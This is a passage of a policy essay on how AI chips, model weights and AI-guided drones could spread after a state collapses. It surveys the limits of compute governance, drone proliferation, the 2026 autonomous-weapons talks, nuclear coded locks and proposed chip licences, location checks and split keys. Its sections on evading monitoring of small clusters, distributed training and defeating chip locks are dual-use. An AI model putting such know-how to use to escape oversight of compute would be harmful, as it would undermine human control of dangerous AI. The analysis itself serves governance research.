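All of this happened while the governments involved were working normally and one of the world's richest companies had a strong reason to find the chips. If the country around a data centre collapsed, the American licence rules would still be law, but nobody there would open the boxes to check them. Boxed servers would also be the easiest to carry off, and looters could sell them as new.

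### Why lost chips are hard to replace

A successor government that lost its chips could not make new ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the fast memory that goes into the chips. Barnett observes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Even China is far behind, despite enormous state support. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

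The new government would therefore have to buy chips from abroad, and foreign suppliers could refuse to sell until they trusted it. That gives outsiders influence over anyone who wants to rebuild a large data centre, but hardly any over a group that needs eight chips, because so many are already in circulation. Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next generation by October 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI uses to check its own model.

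Most of these chips are in countries that do not look close to collapse. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent, and Gomes cites a count of only 30 countries where public cloud companies offer AI chips. But a war over Taiwan could stop chip production for everyone. Existing chips would then become much more valuable, and people would have more reason to steal them.

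### How long chips last

If chips wore out quickly, a collapsed state's stock of them would soon stop mattering. The companies that own the most chips disagree about how long they last. In 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its write-off period to five and a half years. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic.

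Disputes about how long AI chips remain useful are mostly about when a chip stops being worth the cost of its electricity to a company that could buy a better one. A group with one stolen model and no other supplier would keep using a chip until it broke. Microsoft was still renting out Nvidia's K80, a 2014 design, in 2023.

Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty chips and another 72 from their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If each had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed per year at that rate. The true rate of permanent failures was probably lower, since restarting or resetting a chip fixes many faults.

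Even if 9 percent of chips failed each year, a looter with 64 would still have about 40 working after five years and 25 after ten, enough for three eight-chip servers if the boards and power supplies also survived. Dust, heat and an erratic power supply would shorten these times, perhaps by a lot, and old chips may fail faster than the new ones Meta was using. But a looter who needs only eight chips can repair some servers with parts from the broken ones. A training run that uses all the chips at a 100,000-chip site would have no such spares. At Meta's rate, it would have a chip or memory fault about every hour, and somebody would have to keep finding and replacing the bad parts.

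### Is compute the easiest part of AI to control?

Many researchers think that controlling chips is a way to control dangerous AI, because chips are physical objects that can be counted and only a few factories make them. This argument holds up well for training, and a collapse even helps. A site that needs 125 megawatts, a fast internal network and a steady supply of spare parts will stop without anyone shutting it down once the people who run it leave.

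The argument is weak for inference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 466,000 physical chips into China. Those would make fewer than five clusters of 100,000, and only if somebody could gather them all in one place. Split into groups of 16, the same chips could run a one-terabyte model in about 29,000 separate places. Barnett's own plan for restraining AI would leave small clusters unmonitored, and he thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on one of them. To prevent that, inspectors would have to find and monitor equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard.

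The advantage for training may not last either. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects are probably easy to observe now because leading models need many thousands of chips, but that this could change. Their open research questions include whether controlling AI through compute is viable.

Better algorithms are one reason this could change. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computation needed for a given ability by between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the low rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. At the high rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. The high rate is unlikely to last long, but even the low one would eventually bring today's leading models within reach of a modest looted data centre. Leading developers would have more capable models by then, so this matters mainly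 if today's models are already dangerous enough.

Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results at every step, so they must be close together. Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sending the others a summary small enough for an ordinary internet connection. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model this way on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model had only 10 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but Barnett reports that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

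He suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A collapsed state would have nobody to inspect the clusters or watch the network, but it would also be a poor place to train a model, since every site would still need power and engineers. Spreading training over many sites would probably be more useful to a developer hiding from regulators in a country with a working electricity supply.

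## How autonomous weapons would spread

A leading language model needs a server full of AI chips to run at a useful speed, but the AI in an attack drone can run on one small onboard chip. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a chip roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A model with ten million parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Controls on large data centres do almost nothing to limit AI this small.

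### Who chooses the target

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a remote pilot who watches the camera feed and steers until the drone hits, so the drone usually misses if the enemy jams the radio link.

Other drones can follow a target that a person has chosen. The pilot marks a lorry on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course for it even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that such software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. By her count, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine acquired in 2024 had AI.

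An autonomous weapon picks its own target. Its operator might send it to an area to attack any tank it finds, without knowing which tank that will be or whether any are there.

Governments have argued for over ten years about which weapons count as autonomous. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters in advance.

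The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is autonomous if the attackers name only a class of objects and the weapon decides which of them to attack. If the attackers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves.

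Under a similar test in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. The drone would therefore still count as autonomous if a second computer chose its targets.

If weapons are classified as autonomous by what they can do, a drone that can operate either autonomously or under a pilot's control seems to count even on a day when a pilot flies it by hand. A software update could also turn thousands of ordinary drones into autonomous weapons overnight, so counting the drones in a warehouse wouldn't reveal how many autonomous weapons a country has.

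The public record often can't show whether a pilot or a program steered the drone in an attack. People on the ground see a drone dive at a lorry, and the dive looks much the same either way. The explosion may destroy the drone's memory. Those who know have reasons to mislead, since a manufacturer may boast of autonomy to customers and deny it after a scandal.

Inspectors would struggle to tell apart two otherwise identical drones running different software. Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz think AI has no comparable test yet.

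### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous supposed attack by an autonomous weapon happened in Libya in 2020. Forces allied to the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, were driving back Khalifa Haftar's forces. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives onto its target. The American broadcaster KPBS (2021) reported that the drone can operate manually or autonomously, and that its maker, STM, advertises machine learning and real-time image processing.

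The story is based on two paragraphs in the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a long report on breaches of the arms embargo. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the main one in a teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

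This wording leaves open whether a drone chose its own targets in Libya. The "or" means that piloted aircraft may have carried out any given attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was involved. The sentence about programming describes only what the weapon could do. A drone that can finish an attack without a data link might just be following a lorry that a pilot has already marked. But the panel also called the capability "fire, forget and find", and "find" implies that the drone searches for targets itself.

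The press noticed two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought such an attack would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". Axios said it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died, though it thought the panel implied that they had. The implication comes from the other paragraph, in which the panel wrote that both kinds of aircraft had continually harassed Haftar's forces and that those forces had "suffered significant casualties". Commentary in the ICRC casebook points out that the panel never stated outright that the autonomous weapons killed people.

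The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the American military academy at West Point, more cautiously called the reported attack in Libya a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. STM, the drone's Turkish maker, denied that it could make autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. UN News' *Libya arms embargo ‘totally ineffective’*, which summarises the 548-page UN report, does not mention the drone, which suggests that the UN's press office did not consider the attack the main news.

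The Kargu-2 was an autonomous weapon under the September 2026 definition if it could pick out its own targets, even if pilots flew every attack. STM's denial is evidence that it couldn't, but the company had something to lose by admitting it could. A Kargu-2 was probably in Libya, but nobody has published a flight log, an operator's account or the name of a victim that would settle whether it chose a target there.

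The Kargu-2 drone reached Libya from Turkey, a functioning state that backed one side in the war, rather than from a looted depot. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya complained that when governments control the whole supply chain, outsiders struggle to detect or stop a shipment.

### The parts of an armed drone

A group can get the parts for an armed drone from different sources, and after a collapse some parts would become scarce faster than others.

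| Part | Who supplies it | What happens to the supply after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, motors and batteries | Mostly Chinese makers of civilian drones | Traders can replace them while imports continue; batteries fade within a few years |
| Explosive | Armies and arms factories | Plentiful near looted depots, but every attack uses some up |
| Onboard chip | Nvidia and other makers of chips for robots and cameras | Cheap, and lasts for years unless the drone blows up |
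| Software | Defence companies, volunteers and published research | Anyone can copy it, but it gets less accurate as targets change |
| Trained crew | Armies and other armed groups | Scarce at first, but one pilot can teach many |

Software is the part of an autonomous weapon that spreads most easily, but it isn't always useful to its new owner. A recognition model only finds things that resemble its training pictures, and somebody has to collect those pictures. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Someone who stole the finished model wouldn't have to collect the pictures, but the model would be no help in a war on land. In a civil war, fighters on all sides often drive the same pick-up trucks as civilians, so software that attacks every pick-up truck would kill civilians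 and the owner's allies too.

A commander who didn't care whom an autonomous drone killed would have fewer reservations about using one. In a paper for the August 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) argued that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police and other security forces might start using these weapons.

Autonomy matters so much to armed groups because it can replace the things they find hardest to get, skilled pilots and reliable radio links. A piloted drone needs both for the whole flight. A drone that finds its own target still needs people to prepare it, but it requires less piloting skill and jamming may not stop it.

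### How drone skills travel

Islamic State built the first large drone force of any armed group, using drones that people flew remotely. It bought hobby drones and parts through front companies and friendly middlemen. In 2018, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced the purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. He estimated that at its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out 60 to 100 or more drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who then led American special operations forces, recalled a day in the battle for Mosul when the group flew 70 drones in 24 hours, with 12 overhead at once. He said the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped.

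The programme did not depend on one expert. Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman who had run a computer company in Wales, organised much of the early buying. An American air strike killed him in December 2015, but the programme's busiest months came more than a year later. Papers that a researcher collected in Mosul, including standard forms for drone crews to fill in about each mission, help to explain why. The group had written its methods down, so newcomers could learn them. It lost the ability to fly drones on this scale only when it lost its cities and workshops.

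Islamic State's affiliates went on using drones elsewhere. In December 2024 its branch in north-eastern Nigeria attacked an army base with several armed drones and wounded five soldiers. It isn't clear whether the branch learned from visiting trainers, from videos or by trial and error.

Far more people have learned to fight with drones in Ukraine than Islamic State ever trained. Some have taken those skills to other wars on official orders. David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post in December 2024 that Ukrainian military intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that was about to overthrow Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. His sources thought the help played only a modest role, and the rebels already had their own drone unit. But 20 operators who can teach others are easy to move, and they probably mattered more than the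 150 drones, which would soon be used up.

Criminals may also be learning to use drones in Ukraine. In 2025 Mexican intelligence officers reportedly warned Ukraine that drug cartel members had joined its foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, and Ukrainian investigators opened an inquiry. Nobody has published how many joined, or whether any went home and taught others. Many Colombian men have also volunteered to fight in Ukraine, and officials in Colombia blamed a drone for an attack on a police helicopter that killed 13 officers in August 2025. A link to Ukraine is plausible but not established, since Colombian armed groups had begun using drones earlier.

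As far as anyone has shown, all these drones had pilots. By March 2026 fighters had used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, but no published case proves that an armed group has used a drone that chose its own target. The evidence from Islamic State and Ukraine is about how quickly people and methods spread, but software should spread at least as quickly, because the person carrying it doesn't need to understand it.

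### What would happen to a large stockpile

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small, remotely piloted attack drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month. Ukraine's government has kept working through years of invasion, so this is only a guide to the size of modern stocks. If a state with the same rate of supply collapsed with one month's drones in storage and 1 percent of them went missing, those 3,750 drones would be enough for about three years of attacks at 100 a month, close to Islamic State's peak rate.

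If the state dissolved, its successor would probably inherit most of the drone pilots, provided it paid them. The drones would be much harder to account for than Soviet warheads were, because small drones go to ordinary units, local workshops and volunteers, who use them up within weeks and have little reason to keep exact records. If several new states emerged, they might also quarrel over the drone factories.

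If a state collapsed and no successor took over, looters would carry off drones and their shells, much as looters emptied depots in Iraq and Libya. The departure of unpaid pilots and programmers would be more serious. Soldiers could stop some of the trucks carrying Libya's heavy guns, but a border patrol would find no weapons on a drone pilot who took a commercial flight with the software on a phone and planned to buy an airframe on arrival.

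If a drone company failed in a working state, the police would still guard its explosives, which are dangerous and hard to buy legally. Its software would be less secure, for the same reasons that a bankrupt AI company's model weights would be. Institutional failure would therefore mostly spread software, while a general collapse would spread the explosives and other hardware as well.

Drones share some of the weaknesses that limited the harm from Libya's old anti-aircraft missiles. Batteries lose capacity, munitions run out, and hills or jamming can cut a radio link. The missiles were severely limited because shops do not sell their gripstocks and batteries. A drone made from civilian parts can use whatever battery or motor a trader has in stock. A military model such as the Kargu-2 is probably closer to the missiles, because its owner depends on the maker for spare parts and munitions.

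Jamming also depends on people to operate the jammers. In Ukraine, each side keeps changing its drones' frequencies and software because the other keeps finding ways to jam them, and a drone can be out of date within months. Some pilots now control their drones through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. In a collapsed state, if nobody ran jammers, an old piloted drone with an ordinary radio might keep working until its batteries wore out.

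The number of attacks would still depend on trade. A group could store old missiles for years, but one that loses a drone in every attack needs a steady supply and would run short within weeks or months if foreign traders stopped selling to it.

### Treaties, export limits and the talks of 2026

The government experts agreed their report in September, after 30 formal days of meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced a consensus among 128 countries. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed text defines autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them and requires human judgement and control. It also lists ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life and addresses responsibility. Austria's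 delegate complained that a few countries had forced deletions and major changes in the last week, and that the result fell well short of Austria's hopes.

The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so opposition from a few countries, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block one. On 21 November the members instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument", and will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

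Their positions are a long way apart:

- The United States prefers voluntary standards.
- Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.
- Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, has said the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wants a binding protocol.

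Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the support, because Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". He has a point, since the experts now have a definition and a deadline, but the earliest possible treaty is still years away.

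A treaty needs governments to carry it out, and a militia that had seized an arsenal would be unlikely to obey it. But a treaty could still help if it led states to build fewer weapons that choose their own targets, because there would be fewer to loot after a government collapsed. The benefit would be smaller if an engineer could turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous one with a software update.

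The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but it binds only the Pentagon. National rules like this depend on officers who obey a ministry, and they would lapse if that ministry collapsed.

Export limits are more promising, because the customs officers who enforce them work in supplying countries, where the government still functions. These limits could restrict military munitions and complete weapons, but would do much less to restrict motors, cameras and small chips, which have too many civilian uses. Gupta and Reddie argue that controls should depend on what a system can do in tests that experts keep up to date, rather than on how much computing power went into it. That would cover small models that fall below the present thresholds, but somebody would have to find and test the software first. Export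 limits don't work when the supplying government is itself arming one side, as Turkey was in Libya.

Of these measures, only required technical locks, such as a drone that will not arm without a valid authorisation, might keep working after a weapons store is looted. Manufacturers would have to build them in while a state could still require it. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, introduced a milder restriction in 2017 by programming its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but determined users could get round it. Outsiders would also need to check that a lock worked, and governments may not let them. In September Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

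## Locks that work without a guard

The United States has put coded locks called permissive action links on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. They are the best available evidence on how long a lock can protect a dangerous device after its guards have left. Engineers have proposed similar locks for AI chips and model weights, and some of the parts already exist.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

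The locks on American nuclear weapons were first meant to stop America's allies from using them. Around 1960, an American inspection team toured air bases in Germany and Turkey and found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with fully operational nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) also lists enemy states, terrorists and rogue American troops among those the locks had to stop.

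President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, despite strong opposition from the armed forces. Officers resented the idea that they might misuse the weapons, and worried that a lock would fail when they needed a weapon to work. They accepted the locks once they saw they could move locked weapons close to the front, because Soviet troops who captured one could not use it. The work took years, and some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974. According to Bellovin, the launch code for missiles based in the United States was 00000000. People who fear that a lock will get in their way can defeat it by choosing a code like that.

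The exact designs are secret, but Bellovin pieced together some general principles from public documents. The lock has to block something the weapon cannot work without. It sits behind a tamper-resistant barrier, and the code is not inside it, so nobody can learn the code by taking the lock apart. After too many wrong codes, the weapon permanently disables itself.

This limit on guesses matters because the codes are short. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about four months. If the lock allowed only ten guesses (the real number is not public), the thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of success.

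The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring a system of "people watching people who watched still other people", in which the army, the KGB and a political officer shared control. That was an active safeguard, so it would have failed if the three had stopped doing their jobs. Moscow evidently added technical controls later, because by 1991 it held codes for the strategic weapons in Ukraine.

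The American government does not describe the locks on its nuclear weapons as unbreakable. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026) defines use control as ensuring that authorised people can use a weapon in time while "precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation". The order also requires measures to recapture stolen weapons, checks that nobody has altered the locks, and regular reviews of new threats. The lock is meant to delay a thief while other people recover the weapon, but after a collapse the lock might still be in place with nobody coming.

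### Could Ukraine have broken the codes?

Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, show that the 1991 promise of joint decisions on nuclear use meant little in practice. A special telephone linked the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to the joint commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, but only he and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had launch authority. Kazakhstan's president told a French minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had issued a decree allowing himself to skip the consultation in an emergency.

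Ukraine wanted a "blocking button" to veto launches from its territory. In April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told the country's Defence Council that nobody could add one without Russia's consent.

It is less clear whether Ukraine could have replaced Russia's controls with its own. While the warheads were still there, TIME reported that senior Russian officers thought Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. Those officers wanted the weapons back, so they had a reason to make the threat sound imminent. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* gives 12 to 18 months for full operational control, but attributes this only to "Western analysts". It also says that making the arsenal independent would have cost nearly $2 billion, and describes a memo that George Bogden found in archival research. In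 it, James Woolsey, a future CIA director, wrote that Ukraine's arms industry was "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". This is more a judgement of Ukraine's industrial capacity than of its ability to break the codes.

The Belfer Center likewise thinks that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked fairly quickly. But Guest (2022), in *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained*, doubts that Ukraine could have gained independent control, and argues that it could not have maintained the warheads anyway. The warheads had a permitted life of about 12 years and were already about eight years old.

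The estimates disagree partly because they cover different tasks. Working out a code is easier than running an arsenal, which may be why the Kyiv Independent cites a longer estimate, five to seven years, for restoring Ukraine's nuclear potential. If 12 to 18 months was right for the codes and Guest is right about the warheads, Ukraine would have had working weapons for two and a half to three years before they passed their permitted age. Nobody can test any of these figures now, and the estimate of 12 to 18 months has no named author or published method.

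A lock that could hold for 18 months would not have lasted even through the talks over removing the strategic warheads from Ukraine. After that, keeping the warheads secure would have depended on Ukraine's decision to disarm and on the officers who kept guarding them.

How long a lock holds depends on who is trying to open it. Ukraine had missile designers, physicists and 176 missiles to study, so its engineers might have needed only a year or so to open one. The same lock might have permanently stopped a militia with a single stolen warhead.

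### When the licence office closes

A lock on an AI chip could use a digital licence, a small file that permits the chip to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of such a lock. A meter on the chip records how much work it has done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The office that issues licences signs each one with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check the signature but not produce one. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so an owner cannot use it on a second chip or use it twice.

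Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days. A fail-closed chip stops when its licence runs out. A fail-open chip keeps working unless the office orders it to stop.

| What happens | Fail-closed chips | Fail-open chips |
|---|---|---|
| The office vanishes | All of them stop within 30 days | All of them keep working, with no limits |
| An intruder seizes the office's keys | The intruder can license looted chips and let everyone else's stop | The intruder can stop chips that are online; looted chips work anyway |

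If the office vanished and renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, half the fail-closed chips would stop within 15 days. Once the chips stopped, looters could not use them, but neither could any hospital or university that had them. Fail-open chips would keep working without disruption, but the lock would offer no protection from the first day.

If chips stop working without a valid licence, theft of the key used to sign licences is worse than closure of the office that issues them, because the thief could issue licences indistinguishable from genuine ones. The surviving officials could create a new key, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the public key in memory that nobody can change, so existing chips would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key. Designers could build in a second, emergency key that allows the first to be replaced, but somebody would have to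 guard that key too.

A fail-closed licence works best when the office that renews it is outside the collapsing state. If looters emptied a data centre in a failed state and the office was in Washington, officials there would only have to stop renewing the chips' licences. They would not need soldiers, local police or the chips' exact location. But they would have to notice the collapse and know the serial numbers of the chips that had been in the building.

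How long a 30-day licence lasts also depends on how the chip measures time. A calendar licence needs a clock that keeps running while the chip has no power and that the owner can't reset. Many designs would meter work instead, because that is easier to do securely. A licence for 30 days of running time, or 720 hours, would last a looter 90 days at eight hours a day, and it wouldn't run down while the stolen chip sat unused.

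### Which locks already exist

Four kinds of lock could protect AI, and they are at very different stages.

| Safeguard | What exists in 2026 | What is still a proposal | What somebody must renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Encrypted storage, and chips that protect a model while it runs | Keys that several outside holders control together | The service that releases keys, and its security updates |
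| Approved software only | Checks on a chip's basic software when it starts | Chips that run only approved models | The list of approved software and its signatures |
| Location checks | Demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 | A legal requirement for exported chips | Timing servers, network links and staff to follow up alerts |
| Expiring licences | Paid licences that unlock features on some Intel processors | Licences that an AI chip needs in order to run | Every licence, each time it runs out |

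A developer can encrypt the file of weights so that it is useless without a key. A typical key has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 possibilities. It has to be that long because a limit on guesses would not work for a file, since a thief can make a thousand copies and guess at all of them. Nobody will guess a key this long, so a stolen drive should stay unreadable for many years, even if nobody is left to protect it.

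Encrypted weights become vulnerable when a computer decrypts them to run the model. Nvidia's H100 chip encrypts data as it moves between the chip and the rest of the computer. A separate server can then release the decryption key only to a chip that proves it is running the expected software. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100's protection covered one chip at a time, whereas a one-terabyte model needs at least eight. Nvidia says that its next generation, Blackwell, also protects the links between chips.

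If the key server is in another country, a power cut would lock the model, because the chips' memory goes blank and they would have to fetch the key again. This suits a collapse, when electricity would probably fail early. The protection fails if an administrator has saved the key, or an unencrypted copy of the weights, on a disk in the same building. The lock would also prevent a legitimate successor from opening the model.

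**Approved software.** Many computers already use Secure Boot, which checks the signature on a machine's basic software and stops the machine from starting if the signature is wrong. Extending this to whole models is only a proposal. Barnett mentions it as a way to cope if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, but warns that people might find ways around such monitoring or not trust it. If the office that approved software closed, chips would keep running whatever it had already approved and would reject everything new, including security fixes. A developer's own servers would presumably have approval to run its models, so looters who took a server along with the weights might get past this lock.

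O'Gara and colleagues also discuss letting chips connect only to a fixed group of other chips. This is meant to prevent large training runs, though a small group could still run a finished model. After a collapse, it would also make it much harder for looters to repair one server with parts from another, as they normally do, because the chips would work only with their original group. The same restriction would inconvenience honest owners, and how to replace broken chips securely is still an open question.

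**Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst when the timing is inconclusive.

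*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The industry disagrees about whether it would work for millions of chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

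The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that timing checks would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads, but warns that their serious shortcomings have had too little attention. One of the researchers told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had compared costs in more than ten million simulated scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up leads, and wants an independent organisation to run the servers.

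Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved the bill in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and in early December it was still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could also choose on-site audits instead of timing checks, and the text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced.

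On its own, a location check can raise an alarm but can't stop a chip from working. Looters can disconnect the chip, and the server then detects only that it has stopped responding. If a whole data centre stopped responding, officials abroad would at least know that something was wrong, and if they also issued the chips' licences, they could decline to renew them.

**Expiring licences.** Intel has sold licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, so the basic idea has worked commercially. No AI chip is known to need such a licence to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding the requirement through a software update, and estimates that existing chips with some fairly common security features could support this within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a regulator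 or treaty body give each chip a budget of calculations. Governments could then pause AI development by refusing to extend the budget.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* concedes that attackers might defeat a software-based lock, but argues that the equipment could be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This makes the lock a good defence against training a model but a poor one against running a stolen one. If a specialist took a day to unlock each chip (an invented figure), unlocking eight to run a stolen model would take about a week, while unlocking 10,000 for training would take 27 years. As with the Soviet codes, the delay depends on the attacker, but here it also depends on the number of locks.

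### Splitting the key among several holders

An office that holds the only signing key can lose it, or lose control of it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that only a large enough group can recover it. With five holders and any three needed, the method works like this:

- The office draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the value of the key.
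- It gives each holder one point on the curve and destroys the original key.
- Any three points are enough to redraw the parabola and read off the key.
- Two points fit a different parabola for every possible key, so two holders together learn nothing.

Suppose each holder independently has a 70 percent chance of surviving a crisis with the share intact. The key remains usable if three, four or five of them survive:

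10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or about 84 percent.

If an intruder has a 20 percent chance of seizing each share, the chance of getting at least three is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6 percent.

A single holder facing the same risks would have a 70 percent chance of keeping the key and a 20 percent chance of losing it to an intruder, so splitting the key improves both figures. Requiring more shares to rebuild the key makes theft less likely but increases the chance that the key can't be recovered.

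| Shares needed, out of five | Key remains usable | Intruder gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% |

The results depend heavily on the holders facing separate risks. If all five worked in the same capital and survived or fell together, the figures would go back to 70 and 20 percent, the same as for a single holder. The holders therefore need to be in different countries, preferably ones that would not be on the same side of a war.

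Split keys are already in use. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, has divided the means of restoring its master key among seven people from around the world, any five of whom are enough. For chip licences, the holders would have to act much more often. Newer methods let three of five holders sign a licence together without assembling the whole key, but three people or their computers would still have to respond every month. They would also have to replace lost shares promptly, because once the group had shrunk to three, losing one more would leave it unable to sign.

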